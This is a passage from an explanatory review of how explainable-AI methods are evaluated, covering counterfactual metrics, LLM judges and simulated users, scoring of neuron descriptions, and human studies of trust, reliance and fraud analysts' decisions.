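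The experiment covered only one kind of error in one kind of explanation. Correctness here means overlap with a known region, so 70% correctness doesn't correspond to any particular score on a deletion test. Because there was no group without explanations, we don't know whether the 70% heat maps were merely useless or misled people who would have done better without them.

### Formulas for counterfactuals

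Three metrics are common for counterfactual explanations. In their formulas, x is the original case and x′ is the changed one:

Sparsity = number of features i for which xᵢ ≠ x′ᵢ

Proximity = Σᵢ |xᵢ − x′ᵢ|

Closeness = average distance from x′ to its k nearest cases in the training data

Lower values mean fewer changes, smaller changes, and a result that looks more like real cases. Researchers first rescale the features to make the sizes of changes comparable, for example by having each numeric feature run from −1 to 1.

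Suppose the loans in a dataset run from 12 to 60 months and from 0 to 20,000 marks, and a bank refuses an applicant who wants 5,000 marks over 48 months. One counterfactual shortens the loan to 24 months, a change of half the range, which gives a sparsity of 1 and a proximity of 1.0. Another shortens the loan to 42 months and reduces it to 4,000 marks, which gives a sparsity of 2 and a proximity of 0.25 + 0.10 = 0.35. The first is better on sparsity, but the second is better on proximity. The applicant's choice might depend on whether she can manage with 4,000 marks, which neither formula takes into account. Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, likewise criticise proximity because it may overlook users' preferences and constraints.

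Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, compared these three metrics and four others with people's ratings. The other four were:

- diversity, which is high when the changed features are unrelated to each other
- the oracle score, which is high when a second model agrees that the changed case belongs to the new class
- the trust score, which is high when the changed case is much closer to training cases of its new class than to those of any other
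- completeness, which is the share of the importance of the top five features, according to SHAP, that belongs to the features changed

They generated 991 counterfactuals for three models, which classified mushrooms as edible or poisonous, people by obesity level, and patients by whether they had heart disease. They selected a varied sample of 85 for the study. Each of 167 lay participants rated 12 of these on five questions: whether the prediction was accurate, and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. About 24 people rated each explanation, and the researchers averaged the answers into a single quality score.

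Across all 85 explanations, only the trust score correlated significantly with this quality score. The correlation was 0.307, which accounts for about 9% of the variation. The other six correlations were smaller than 0.1.

Some correlations were much stronger within single datasets, but they were inconsistent across datasets. For mushrooms, sparsity, proximity, closeness and diversity had negative correlations with several of the ratings, from −0.38 to −0.64. For obesity, diversity, the trust score and completeness had positive ones, from 0.37 to 0.52. For heart disease, no correlations were significant. Because the correlations for diversity had opposite signs for mushrooms and obesity, a developer who used one of these datasets to decide whether high or low diversity was better would have made the wrong choice on the other.

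Developers often report several metrics, hoping that together they cover what people want. Liedeker and colleagues tested how well combinations of metrics predict people's ratings by trying all 127 combinations of the seven metrics in five kinds of predictive model. They measured R² on explanations the model had not been trained on. An R² of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always predicting the average rating, and a negative value is worse than that. The best kind of model, the random forest, averaged −0.47. For satisfaction with the heart disease explanations, the case they describe in detail, the best combination used three metrics and reached 0.33, and adding more made the predictions worse.

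The figure of 0.33 probably overstates how well the metrics predict understanding, since it is the best of 127 attempts. But the failures don't show that the metrics contain no useful information, because each model learned from only 20 to 24 explanations, which is very little data for combining up to seven metrics.

### Which changes did people prefer?

Liedeker and colleagues may have interpreted their correlations backwards. They take the mushroom results to show a preference for fewer and smaller changes, and the obesity results to show a preference for fuller explanations. But their rating scale runs from 1 ("definitely yes") to 4 ("definitely no"), so lower numbers are better ratings, and they don't mention reversing it. If they didn't reverse it, the negative correlations for mushrooms mean that people gave better ratings to counterfactuals with more and larger changes, and the trust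 score's correlation of 0.307 means that explanations with higher trust scores received worse ratings.

The average ratings suggest that at least the published numbers are not reversed. Understandability averaged 1.87 and sufficiency of detail 2.12. *An Empirical Investigation of Users’ Assessment of XAI Explanations* (Liedeker, Düsing and colleagues, 2024), an earlier experiment with the same questions and scale, found that people were more likely to call an explanation understandable than detailed enough. The newer averages fit that result only if lower numbers mean better ratings. Participants in the earlier experiment also found explanations with more features more sufficiently detailed, which fits a preference for more changes.

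Still, the researchers may have reversed the ratings before calculating the correlations and not said so, which would make their interpretation correct. The direction of people's preferences is therefore uncertain. The results are inconsistent between datasets either way, because reversing the scale would change the sign of every correlation.

### How strong the evidence on counterfactuals is

With 25 or 30 explanations per dataset, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 and would often have missed weaker ones. Liedeker and colleagues argue that this is enough, because a metric that could replace people's ratings would correlate strongly with them. But individual participants agreed little about the same explanation, and even their average ratings were only modestly reliable, which limits how high any correlation can be. If the average ratings had a reliability of 0.5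 (an invented figure, since the researchers don't give one), a metric that perfectly matched people's underlying opinion would be expected to correlate with the ratings at only √0.5, or about 0.71. For a metric with a true correlation of 0.6, the expected correlation would be about 0.42, which the study could easily have missed. The 85 explanations also received similar quality scores, with a standard deviation of 0.22 on a four-point scale, so there was little variation to predict.

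The ratings are also opinions, and nobody tested whether participants could predict what the model would do. A fifth of the quality score comes from a question about whether the prediction was accurate, which isn't about the explanation. Lay people may also not know whether a change in a clinical measurement is plausible, which could be one reason nothing predicted the heart disease ratings. The study gives good reason not to use these metrics as substitutes for lay people's opinions. It is still unknown whether the metrics predict understanding or doctors' opinions.

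One possible remedy is to build metrics from human judgements. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, Domnich, Veski and Välja (2026) predict people's satisfaction from their ratings of other qualities, such as feasibility, but people must still supply those ratings. *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* introduces a score for image explanations that is trained on a dataset of human judgements and then needs no further participants. However, it predicts people's preferences, which may not reflect their understanding. In Baer and colleagues' study, many participants believed they understood an AI that their group could barely predict.

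### What a high score licenses

A good score on a deletion test supports the claim that removing the features a heat map highlights changes the model's output, at least with the replacement values used in the test. A sparsity of 1 means that each counterfactual changes a single feature. Neither result is enough to claim that users will understand the model better, or that a method with a slightly higher score will help them more.

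Low scores may be more useful. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, people who saw badly wrong explanations could do little more than guess, which gives developers a reason to reject such explanations. But the experiment does not give a cut-off for other metrics, and a badly chosen replacement value can also cause a low score. For heat maps, the evidence so far supports using metrics to discard the worst candidates, then testing the rest with the people who will use them.

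## Can language models stand in for human judges?

Formulas are poor predictors of what people understand, and studies with people are slow and expensive. A large language model (LLM) might be a practical compromise, because it can rate thousands of explanations in a day. Researchers use LLMs either as judges or as simulated users. An LLM judge rates an explanation on stated criteria, as a survey participant would (T-FIX uses one to match claims to expert criteria). A simulated user takes a forward-simulation test, in which it predicts what the explained model will do. Unlike the judge's opinions, these predictions can be marked right or wrong, but for both uses we need to know whether people would have produced similar results.

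### Eight qualities and four roles

*XAI-Arena* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge explanations from five methods, including SHAP, LIME and a counterfactual method. Each prompt gave the model one of four personas: machine learning developer, data scientist, manager, or end user with no technical background. The model rated eight qualities from 1 to 7.

| Quality | What the judge rated | Mean rating |
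|---|---|---|
| Clarity | How clearly the explanation is presented | 5.70 |
| Perceived simplicity | How intuitive it is | 5.03 |
| Interpretability | How understandable it is overall | 4.82 |
| Faithfulness | How closely it reflects the model's real reasoning | 4.23 |
| Task adequacy | Whether it gives enough information to judge the prediction | 4.09 |
| Trust calibration | Whether it helps the reader trust the model neither too much nor too little | 3.77 |
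| Transparency | How clearly it reveals the model's inner workings | 3.03 |
| Actionability | How much it helps the reader take the right next step | 2.89 |

To check the judge's ratings, the researchers recruited 48 people online. Each person rated six explanations of predictions about whether one customer would leave a phone company. The main comparison used the four text-only explanations. Each was rated on eight qualities, giving 32 pairs of average ratings, one from the people and one from the judge. The rank correlation across these pairs was 0.693, which the researchers describe as strong.

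The correlations for single qualities varied much more. They were 1.0 for simplicity and transparency, 0.389 for clarity, 0.2 for trust calibration and −0.894 for actionability, where the judge almost reversed people's order. Each correlation is based on only four explanations. A random ranking of four explanations has a 1 in 24 chance of matching people's order exactly, so both the perfect correlations and the negative one are weak evidence of how well the judge agrees with people.

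### What a pooled correlation can hide

The pooled figure rests on more data, but it can be high even if the judge consistently prefers the wrong explanation. Here are some invented ratings of two explanations, A and B:

| Quality | People, A | People, B | Judge, A | Judge, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 5.8 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 5.8 |
| Task adequacy | 4.2 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Actionability | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 3.0 |

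People rate A higher than B on every quality and the language model judge rates B higher than A on every quality, yet the rank correlation across the six pairs is 0.83. The correlation is high because people and the model both rate each explanation higher on clarity than on actionability.

Something similar could explain much of the 0.693 correlation, because the judge's average ratings in XAI-Arena differed by almost three points between clarity and actionability. A developer choosing between two explanation methods needs to know which one people would find clearer, and the pooled correlation doesn't show whether the judge can predict this. A better test would calculate the correlation separately for each quality, using far more than four explanations.

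### Rating faithfulness without access to the model

The judge saw the explanation, the prediction and some of the input values but could not run the model, so it was no better placed to judge faithfulness than the human raters Jacovi and Goldberg warn about. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues compared the faithfulness ratings for SHAP and LIME with the results of a deletion test. The correlation was −0.127, so explanations with higher ratings tended to do very slightly worse on the test. Deletion tests have their own flaws, so this doesn't prove that the ratings were wrong, but it gives no reason to use the ratings as a measure of faithfulness.

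The ratings may partly reflect each method's reputation. The prompts named the method, and the choice of method accounted for about 87% of the variation in faithfulness ratings. GPT-5.4 was presumably trained on many texts that describe SHAP as well founded and LIME as unstable. Researchers could test this by removing the names from the prompts, or by labelling random scores as SHAP.

Ratings also depend on which model is the judge. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 rated the same explanations, and their ratings correlated at 0.80 for simplicity but only 0.39 for task adequacy. For overall interpretability, Claude's ratings were essentially uncorrelated with those of a smaller model, Mistral Small 4 (−0.015).

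### Judges with an answer key

LLM judges do better when they can compare an explanation with a reference answer. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) studied explanations of circuits, groups of a model's internal parts that carry out a task together. They used small models built to follow known programs, so they knew what each part did. AI agents investigated and explained the circuits, and two LLM judges and two graduate students rated the explanations. The last two columns give their agreement (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect).

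| What they rated | Did the judges have a reference answer? | Judges and people | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of each part's role | Yes | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Description of the circuit's task | Yes | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Whether the agent's planned experiment would test its hypothesis | No | 0.48 | 0.46 |

When there is a reference answer, the judge only has to decide whether two descriptions mean the same thing. Rating an experiment requires more judgement, and even the two people agreed only moderately on the ratings. Khan and colleagues decided not to use this third criterion as an official measure.

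Porbeck, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity*, compared LLM judges with people on explanations of software failures. Twelve participants with a software background and three LLM judges marked 24 explanations as pass or fail on four criteria. The researchers conclude that the judges are a reliable substitute for people on the first three criteria in the table below. But people passed most of the explanations, so the last column shows the agreement a judge would get by passing everything.

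| Criterion | Average agreement between judges and people | Agreement from always passing |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies the problem | 86.2% | 91.0% |
| Gives a clear causal chain | 74.3% | 78.1% |
| Suggests useful next steps | 87.5% | 90.3% |
| Is brief | 57.9% | 58.3% |

Passing every explanation would have matched people's judgments slightly better on all four criteria. One judge, Grok-4.1-fast, did pass every explanation for useful next steps, and its 90.3% agreement with people was the highest of the three judges. The judges may be able to recognise bad explanations, but this sample contained too few of them to test this.

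A second experiment gives better evidence that the scores are informative. Porbeck and colleagues gave explanations to an LLM that was trying to fix the bugs. When DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the explanations from three kinds of debugging information, 89% of the fixes passed the test if the explanation scored in the top quarter, compared with 34% if it scored in the bottom quarter. Without an explanation, 50% passed. Some of the gap between the top and bottom quarters may arise because some bugs are easier both to explain and to fix. The explanations were also given to an LLM, so we don't know whether they would help a programmer as much.

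### Simulated users

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested LLMs and people on the same kind of prediction task. Participants saw a yes-or-no question and a model's answer, then predicted the model's answer to a related question. For example, the first question might be whether all birds fly, and the second whether some birds fly. Participants made the prediction first without the model's explanation of its original answer, then with it.

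Explanations raised the accuracy of a weaker LLM simulating a user by about 0.30 and that of a stronger one by about 0.15. The accuracy of 28 people rose by only 0.02, from 0.614 to 0.634, although their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. A developer who relied on the simulated users would have greatly overestimated how much the explanations help people. The exact ratio between the LLMs' gains and the people's is uncertain because the people saw only a subset of the questions, all with explanations from GPT-4.

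The LLMs also seem to have been allowed to decline to guess. On one type of question, the weaker LLM's accuracy without explanations was 0.405, below the 0.5 expected from random guessing. Some of its improvement may therefore have come from answering more often rather than from understanding the model better.

On the questions that people answered, the LLM's predictions matched theirs about 60% of the time, with or without explanations. This is weak agreement, since there were only two possible answers. Hong and Roth found cases where a plausible but irrelevant detail in the explanation led a person to change a correct prediction to a wrong one. Developers can use a simulated user to find such explanations only if it makes the same mistakes as people.

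### Scoring descriptions of a model's internal features

Simulated users are already standard in one area of research, which tries to describe what happens inside language models. The objects of study are single neurons, or internal features, which are patterns of activity that researchers extract from many neurons at once. (These are different from the input features in an attribution.) An LLM reads passages that strongly activate an internal feature and writes a description, such as "legal clauses". Models have far too many internal features for people to check every description, so researchers score them automatically. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, survey the main approaches:

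- In simulation, a second LLM reads the description and predicts how active the internal feature will be at each word of a passage. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity.
- In detection, the LLM decides whether a passage activates the internal feature at all.
- In fuzzing, some words in the passage are marked, and the LLM decides whether they fit the description.
- In causal tests, researchers activate the internal feature artificially and check whether the model's output changes as the description predicts.

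Simulation scores are often low. When OpenAI researchers introduced the method in 2023, only about 1,000 of 307,200 neurons scored 0.8 or higher. The first three tests also measure only whether a description identifies when the internal feature is active, so a description can score well without capturing how the feature affects the output.

Another problem is that a simple rule can get a high score while ignoring the description (Chen, 2026, *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*). Chen examined stored fuzzing results for 500 internal features of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The LLM scorers had a balanced accuracy of 0.838, where guessing would give 0.5. A rule that only counted the marked words reached 0.969.

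The rule works because of how the software builds the test. In passages that activate the internal feature, the software marks only the strongly active words. In the other passages, it sets the number of marks by a calculation that also counts weakly active words. Passages that should get a "no" therefore average 3.6 marks, compared with 1.9 for those that should get a "yes". The 0.969 rule needs the number of marks in the "no" passages as an input. A version without this input still beat the LLM scorers on 500 new internal features, by 0.902 to 0.844, but the result for a second model, Gemma, was inconclusive.

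Simulation has a similar shortcut, because the stored passages are cut so that the most active word is usually in the middle. Always predicting activity at the middle word gives an average correlation of 0.732, regardless of the description.

The LLM scorers may not have been using the shortcuts. When Chen rebuilt the fuzzing test so that the number of marks no longer revealed the answer, one LLM's score changed by only 0.001. The study also didn't show that any published ranking is wrong. But a rule that ignores the description can score 0.969, so a score of 0.838 is not enough to show that the description is good.

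A useful control is to give the scorer a description of the wrong internal feature. On passages cut at random points, one scorer's predictions correlated with the actual activity at 0.331 when it had the right description and 0.013 when it had a wrong one, so it must have been using the description. Researchers could test an LLM judge the same way by swapping the explanation letters of two refused loan applicants. If the faithfulness ratings stayed the same, the judge would be rating the style of the letters.

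### Comparing the judge with one more person

People disagree about explanations, so a language model's agreement with them is hard to interpret without knowing how well another person would have done. He, Shan and colleagues (2026) show in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* that the usual comparison favours the model. Researchers often compare the model's ratings with the median of several people's ratings, but compare each person's ratings with those of one other person at a time. The median is easier to match because it evens out individual quirks.

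Some researchers recommend a matched human baseline. To calculate it, we remove one person from the panel, compare that person's ratings with the median of the others, and repeat this for everyone. In one dataset, six people rated how well programmers' notes explained the reason for a code change. GPT-4's agreement with the median was 0.75 and the matched baseline was 0.78, so GPT-4 was slightly worse than one more person would have been. Comparing GPT-4's score with the 0.69 agreement among the people would have made it look better than them.

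The best published judges fell below the matched baseline overall on all three software datasets that He and colleagues examined. Newer models did not consistently do better. On the programmers' notes, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 scored between 0.60 and 0.64, below the much older GPT-4. The datasets contain ratings of code and of text about code, not of explanations of AI models, but the same calculation would work for any study with several raters. XAI-Arena had 48 raters, though Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues did not report a matched baseline.

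For now, the best-supported use of an LLM judge is a narrow factual check, such as whether a description agrees with a reference answer. Some evidence also supports screening, where a judge removes weak explanations before a study with people, since low-scoring explanations of software failures led to fewer successful repairs. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues propose using judges to screen explanations rather than to replace people. A team should first check that its judge rejects the explanations that people reject, using a sample with many bad ones. It should also check each criterion separately. If the reversed order for actionability in XAI-Arena is real, screening on that rating would remove the explanations that people find most useful.

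The evidence doesn't support using LLM judges to measure trust or usefulness to a particular profession. Whether loan officers trust a model appropriately depends on what they do when it is wrong, and a judge's rating can at best predict what they would say about the model. Telling an LLM that it is a manager doesn't give it a manager's knowledge of the company. XAI-Arena's comparison with people averaged the ratings from all four personas, so it did not test whether the manager persona rates explanations as real managers do.

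## What should a study with people measure, and who should take part?

A loan officer can like an explanation without understanding it, and can trust a model while making worse decisions with it than without it. Researchers therefore need to decide which outcome they care about before they recruit anyone. Six outcomes are easy to confuse:

| Outcome | What it is | How to measure it with loan officers |
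|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Whether people find the explanation adequate | Ratings of its detail or usefulness |
| Felt understanding | Whether people believe they understand the model | Agreement with "I understand how it works" |
| Tested understanding | Whether they can show that they understand it | The share of its decisions they predict correctly |
| Trust | An attitude, the belief that the model will do what they expect, despite some risk | Ratings of confidence in the model |
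| Reliance | A behaviour, acting on the model's output | How often they follow it when it is right and when it is wrong |
| Decision quality | How good the final decisions are | Money lost to defaults and to wrongly refused loans |

Satisfaction, felt understanding and trust come from what people report, and the rest come from what they do.

### The usual questionnaires

Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, proposed scales for satisfaction and trust that researchers still use. They define explanation satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system, so their scale mixes satisfaction with felt understanding. *Features of Explainability* (2022) reworded both scales for an app. These are some of the items:

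| Satisfaction scale | Trust scale |
|---|---|
| "From the explanation, I understand how the app works." | "I am confident in the app. I feel that it works well." |
| "The explanation of how the app works has sufficient detail." | "The outputs of the app are very predictable." |
| "This explanation lets me judge when I should trust and not trust the app." | "I am wary of the app." (agreement lowers the score) |

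Participants rate how much they agree with each item, often on a scale from 1 to 5. A participant can agree with the last satisfaction item and still miss every mistake the app makes.

A high trust score is not always a good result. Another item on the trust scale is that the user can count on the app to be correct all the time. If the app is right 80% of the time, a well-informed user should disagree, so an explanation that gives people a more accurate view of the app could lower the trust score.

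Hoffman and colleagues tested whether the satisfaction scale distinguishes good explanations from bad ones. Eight volunteers rated the good ones much higher, though the difference was just short of statistical significance. The bad explanations were sparse and contained irrelevant details and some errors, so the test doesn't show whether people would also give low ratings to an explanation that is fluent and true but uninformative.

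They also recommend asking about trust several times during a study, because one surprising error can change it quickly. Some researchers ask about distrust separately. In *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025), trust and distrust had a correlation of −0.6, so they were not simply opposites, although neither set of questions was reliable enough to expect −1.

### Warranted trust

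*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) defines trust in terms of a contract, which is whatever a person expects the model to do. People trust a model if they believe it can keep the contract and accept the risk that it won't. Researchers have to state the contract because a loan officer, for example, may trust a model to predict defaults but not to treat applicants equally.

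A model is trustworthy if it can keep the contract. People's trust in a model is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it, so that making the model better or worse would change how much they trust it. Suppose loan officers trust a model because its screens look professional. If its predictions got worse, the officers would trust it as much as before, because the screens would look the same. Their trust is therefore unwarranted, even if the model is good.

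Jacovi and colleagues turn this definition into a test:

1. Measure how much people trust the model.
2. Change how trustworthy it is, for example by making its predictions worse.
3. Measure trust again.

The size of the change in trust indicates how much of the trust is warranted. If people rate their trust at 4.2 out of 5 for a model that is right 90% of the time and 4.1 for a version that is right 60% of the time (invented figures), almost none of their trust is warranted. A useful explanation would widen the gap between the two ratings, while one that is only persuasive would raise both.

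Trust also requires risk. Jacovi and colleagues argue that asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task measures neither trust nor trustworthiness, because people lose nothing if the model is wrong. The researchers judged that only two or three of seven text datasets commonly used to study explanations involve enough effort and risk. Volunteers who decide imaginary loan applications lose no money when a borrower defaults, but researchers can create a small risk by paying them for correct decisions.

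### Reliance on right and wrong outputs

Suppose an AI recommends yes or no in 100 cases and is right in 80 of them. People see its recommendations either without explanations or with them (the numbers are again invented):

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted, of 80 | 64 | 76 |
| Wrong outputs accepted, of 20 | 10 | 18 |
| All outputs accepted | 74 | 94 |
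| Overreliance (wrong outputs accepted) | 10 / 20 = 50% | 18 / 20 = 90% |
| Underreliance (right outputs rejected) | 16 / 80 = 20% | 4 / 80 = 5% |
| Correct decisions | 64 + 10 = 74 | 76 + 2 = 78 |

There are two possible answers, so rejecting a wrong output produces a correct decision. With explanations, people accept 12 more right outputs and 8 more wrong ones, for a net gain of 4 correct decisions. Researchers who report only accuracy would conclude that the explanations help. But the AI alone is right in 80 cases, so people would have done better by accepting every output without reading the explanations.

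The explanations also made people worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones. Without explanations, they accepted 80% of the right outputs and 50% of the wrong ones, a gap of 30 percentage points. With explanations, the gap was 5 points. People's accuracy still rose because the AI was usually right. If people accepted outputs at the same rates but the AI was right in only 60 of 100 cases, the explanations would reduce correct decisions from 68 to 61.

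One kind of mistake may also be more harmful than the other. Here the explanations prevent 12 wrong rejections and cause 8 wrong acceptances, so they do more harm than good if a wrong acceptance is more than 1.5 times as harmful as a wrong rejection.

Counting how often people accept an AI's answer overstates reliance, because they would have reached many of the same answers themselves. Researchers can avoid this by asking participants to decide both before and after seeing the AI's output. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed over 41,000 human decisions from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. When people were initially wrong and the AI was right, they switched to its answer only 34% of the time. When they were initially right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 80% of the time. Underreliance was therefore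 the more common problem in these datasets, and an explanation that made people more sceptical of the AI would probably have made their decisions worse.

### Empty explanations

Shymanski, Brue and Sen ran two experiments to find out whether people's ratings distinguish useful explanations from empty ones. In the chess experiment, reported in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, for example, one move had the empty explanation "This move is the most advantageous" and the useful explanation "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". The newer experiment, reported in *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), used a different task and 189 people recruited from a different website, so the two experiments are separate evidence.

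In the newer one, participants chose when people should start drawing Social Security, the American public pension, to receive the most money over their lifetimes. For someone who should wait until 70, the empty explanation was that starting at 70 pays the most in the long run. The useful one was that this person will live a long time, so higher monthly payments are worth waiting for. A third group received no explanations. Everyone then completed ten test scenarios without help and earned a bonus for accurate choices.

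The average error was 2.52 years after useful explanations, 3.05 after empty ones and 2.87 after none. Useful explanations were significantly better than empty ones. They led to significantly higher bonuses than no explanations, but the difference in average error was not significant.

Shymanski and colleagues conclude that participants found empty and useful explanations equally satisfying, but only one of their three ratings supports this. On that rating, satisfaction with the AI agent, the two groups were equal to within half a point on a seven-point scale. It includes the statement "I enjoyed the AI agent", so it may partly measure how pleasant the agent was. The other two ratings tended to be higher for useful explanations, but the results established neither a difference nor equality. The researchers also expected people to prefer empty explanations to none, but neither experiment found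 this.

Participants who made smaller errors tended to report more satisfaction with the practice session (the correlation between satisfaction and error was −0.39). However, they had seen their errors and bonuses before they answered the survey, so knowing how well they had done may have influenced their ratings. Asking for ratings before the test would avoid this problem.

### Guessing an agent's goal

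In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) found an even clearer mismatch between how well people felt they understood an AI agent and how well they did when tested. They trained four agents to play the video game Ms. Pac-Man, rewarding each for a different goal: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life quickly. For each question, 100 participants saw a moment from the game with an explanation of an agent's behaviour, and chose which of the four goals the agent had. Participants were right 34.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

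| Explanation | Correct goal | Self-rated understanding, 1 to 5 | Correct when "very confident" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment from the agent's training | 53.0% | 3.56 | 60.3% |
| Forecast of the agent's future rewards | 34.9% | 3.01 | 35.5% |
| Description of the agent's next action | 28.7% | 3.50 | 20.8% |
| Heat map over the game screen | 22.5% | 3.23 | 24.4% |

(The forecasts' score equals the overall average by coincidence.) Participants felt they understood the next-action descriptions almost as well as the videos, yet they did little better than chance with the descriptions. When they were very confident about an answer based on a description, they were right only 20.8% of the time. They rated the forecasts lowest for understanding, although the forecasts produced the second-best results.

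The forecasts worked well for only one goal. The agent trying to lose a life was the only one with negative rewards, so participants could recognise it from the minus signs. For the other three goals, their answers were close to chance. Each participant answered only four questions per type of explanation. Towers and colleagues did not check whether people were still paying attention, so some of the poor results may come from careless answers. But inattention would not explain why people felt they understood the descriptions so well. Many participants in Baer and colleagues' heat-map experiment were also mistaken about how well they understood the AI.

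### One fraud team, two experiments

Two experiments with professional fraud analysts show how much a study's design can affect its results. An online retailer uses a random forest to give each order a fraud score. Software approves low-scoring orders and declines high-scoring ones, and analysts review the uncertain ones in between.

In *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021), three of these analysts reviewed orders in three stages. They saw only the order data for 200 orders, then the data and the fraud score for another 200. In the last stage, they also saw an explanation for each order, and they reviewed 300 orders with each of three attribution methods: SHAP, LIME and TreeInterpreter, a method for models built from decision trees. Each explanation listed the six most influential features, with those pointing to fraud in red and those pointing to a legitimate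 order in green.

The analysts judged 62% of the orders correctly with the data alone. Adding the score reduced this to 51%, which was no better than guessing, because half the orders in the experiment were fraudulent. With explanations, accuracy was between 57% and 60%, but Jesus and colleagues report that the improvement over the score alone was not statistically significant.

The middle stage was essential for interpreting these results. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) criticises an earlier study of five anaesthetists for lacking such a stage. That study compared doctors working alone with doctors who saw both a prediction and an explanation, so the prediction alone might have produced the whole benefit.

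Amarasinghe and colleagues then repeated the fraud experiment with the same three analysts and model, but with orders the analysts had not seen. They made the experiment more like the analysts' normal work and added several checks.

| Design choice | 2021 | 2022 | What the change revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of orders that were fraudulent | 50% | 15%, the real rate | Approving everything would be about 85% accurate, so accuracy says little |
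| Measure of correct decisions | Accuracy | Revenue lost through errors | The score raised accuracy but did not significantly reduce losses |
| Options | Approve or decline | Approve, decline or pass to a senior analyst | The score cut referrals from 5.9% to 2.2%, and explanations made no significant difference |
| Fake explanations | None | Random features, or irrelevant ones | Analysts decided about as well with fake explanations as with real ones |
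| Orders per condition | 200 or 300 | 500 | SHAP and TreeInterpreter significantly slowed the analysts down |
| Questions after each decision | Only with explanations | In every condition | Explanations raised confidence without improving decisions |
| Interviews | None | With all three analysts | The analysts worked as they normally would, and wanted explanations that save time |

Since all the changes came at once, the experiment can't show which of them caused the difference in results.

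### Counting money instead of errors

The retailer loses more from an approved fraud than from a blocked legitimate order of the same value. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore measured percent dollar regret, the share of possible revenue that the analysts' errors cost. With the values they chose, it is:

Regret = (0.8 × value of blocked legitimate orders + 3 × value of approved frauds) / (4 × value of all legitimate orders)

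The 4 is the value of the current order, counted as 1, plus a satisfied customer's future orders, which they estimate are worth three times as much. Blocking a legitimate order has a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing the future orders, so the expected loss is 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8. The separate figure of 3 covers the lost goods, card fees and the risk of attracting more fraud.

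Suppose an analyst reviews 100 orders worth $100 each, of which 15 are fraudulent. If she blocks 10 legitimate orders and approves 5 frauds, she is 85% accurate and her regret is 6.8%. A colleague who blocks 2 legitimate orders and approves 10 frauds is more accurate, at 88%, but costs the retailer more, with a regret of 9.3%.

The results of the two experiments were:

| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Regret, 2022 | Seconds per order, 2022 |
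|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order data | 62.0% | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79.2 |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51.3 |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67.3 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 80.9% | 10.0% | 65.6 |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 83.2% | 11.6% | 57.7 |
| Data, score and random features | not tested | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56.3 |
| Data, score and irrelevant features | not tested | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62.2 |

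In 2022, LIME had both the highest accuracy and the highest regret, although it did not differ significantly from the score alone on either.

The two experiments differ less on explanations than Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest when they call their conclusions drastically different from those of the first. They write that Jesus and colleagues credited explanations with a statistically significant gain in accuracy, but neither experiment found a significant gain over the score alone. The results differ more clearly on the score itself, which lowered accuracy by 11 percentage points in 2021 and raised it by almost 6 in 2022.

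The share of fraudulent orders may explain this reversal. Analysts who are used to seeing little fraud may do badly when half the orders are fraudulent. In 2021, they caught only 25% to 36% of the frauds, depending on what they were shown. If so, the first experiment partly measured how analysts cope with an unfamiliar mix of orders.

The second experiment adds evidence that explanations had drawbacks. The analysts took 14 to 16 seconds longer per order with TreeInterpreter and SHAP than with the score alone. They were sure of between 27% and 36% of their decisions with real explanations, compared with 24% with the score alone, but their decisions were no better. They could still recognise a nonsensical explanation, and rated the information as much worse when the explanation listed random or irrelevant features.

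Some of the differences in speed should be interpreted with caution. The times include a ten-minute penalty for each order passed to a senior analyst, so the drop in referrals accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds that the score saved. The analysts also saw the conditions in a fixed order. SHAP was the first explanation, and the fake explanations came last, when the analysts may have learned to ignore the explanation box.

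The experiment is also too small to show that explanations had no effect on correct decisions. Each condition had 500 orders and a fraud rate of 15%, so only about 75 frauds. The analysts caught 49% of them with the score alone and 38% to 41% with real explanations. This difference was not significant, but if it is real, the explanations seriously worsened fraud detection. Amarasinghe and colleagues point out that the three participants were all the analysts available for this work, so a larger version would need a different company.

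### Experts and lay people

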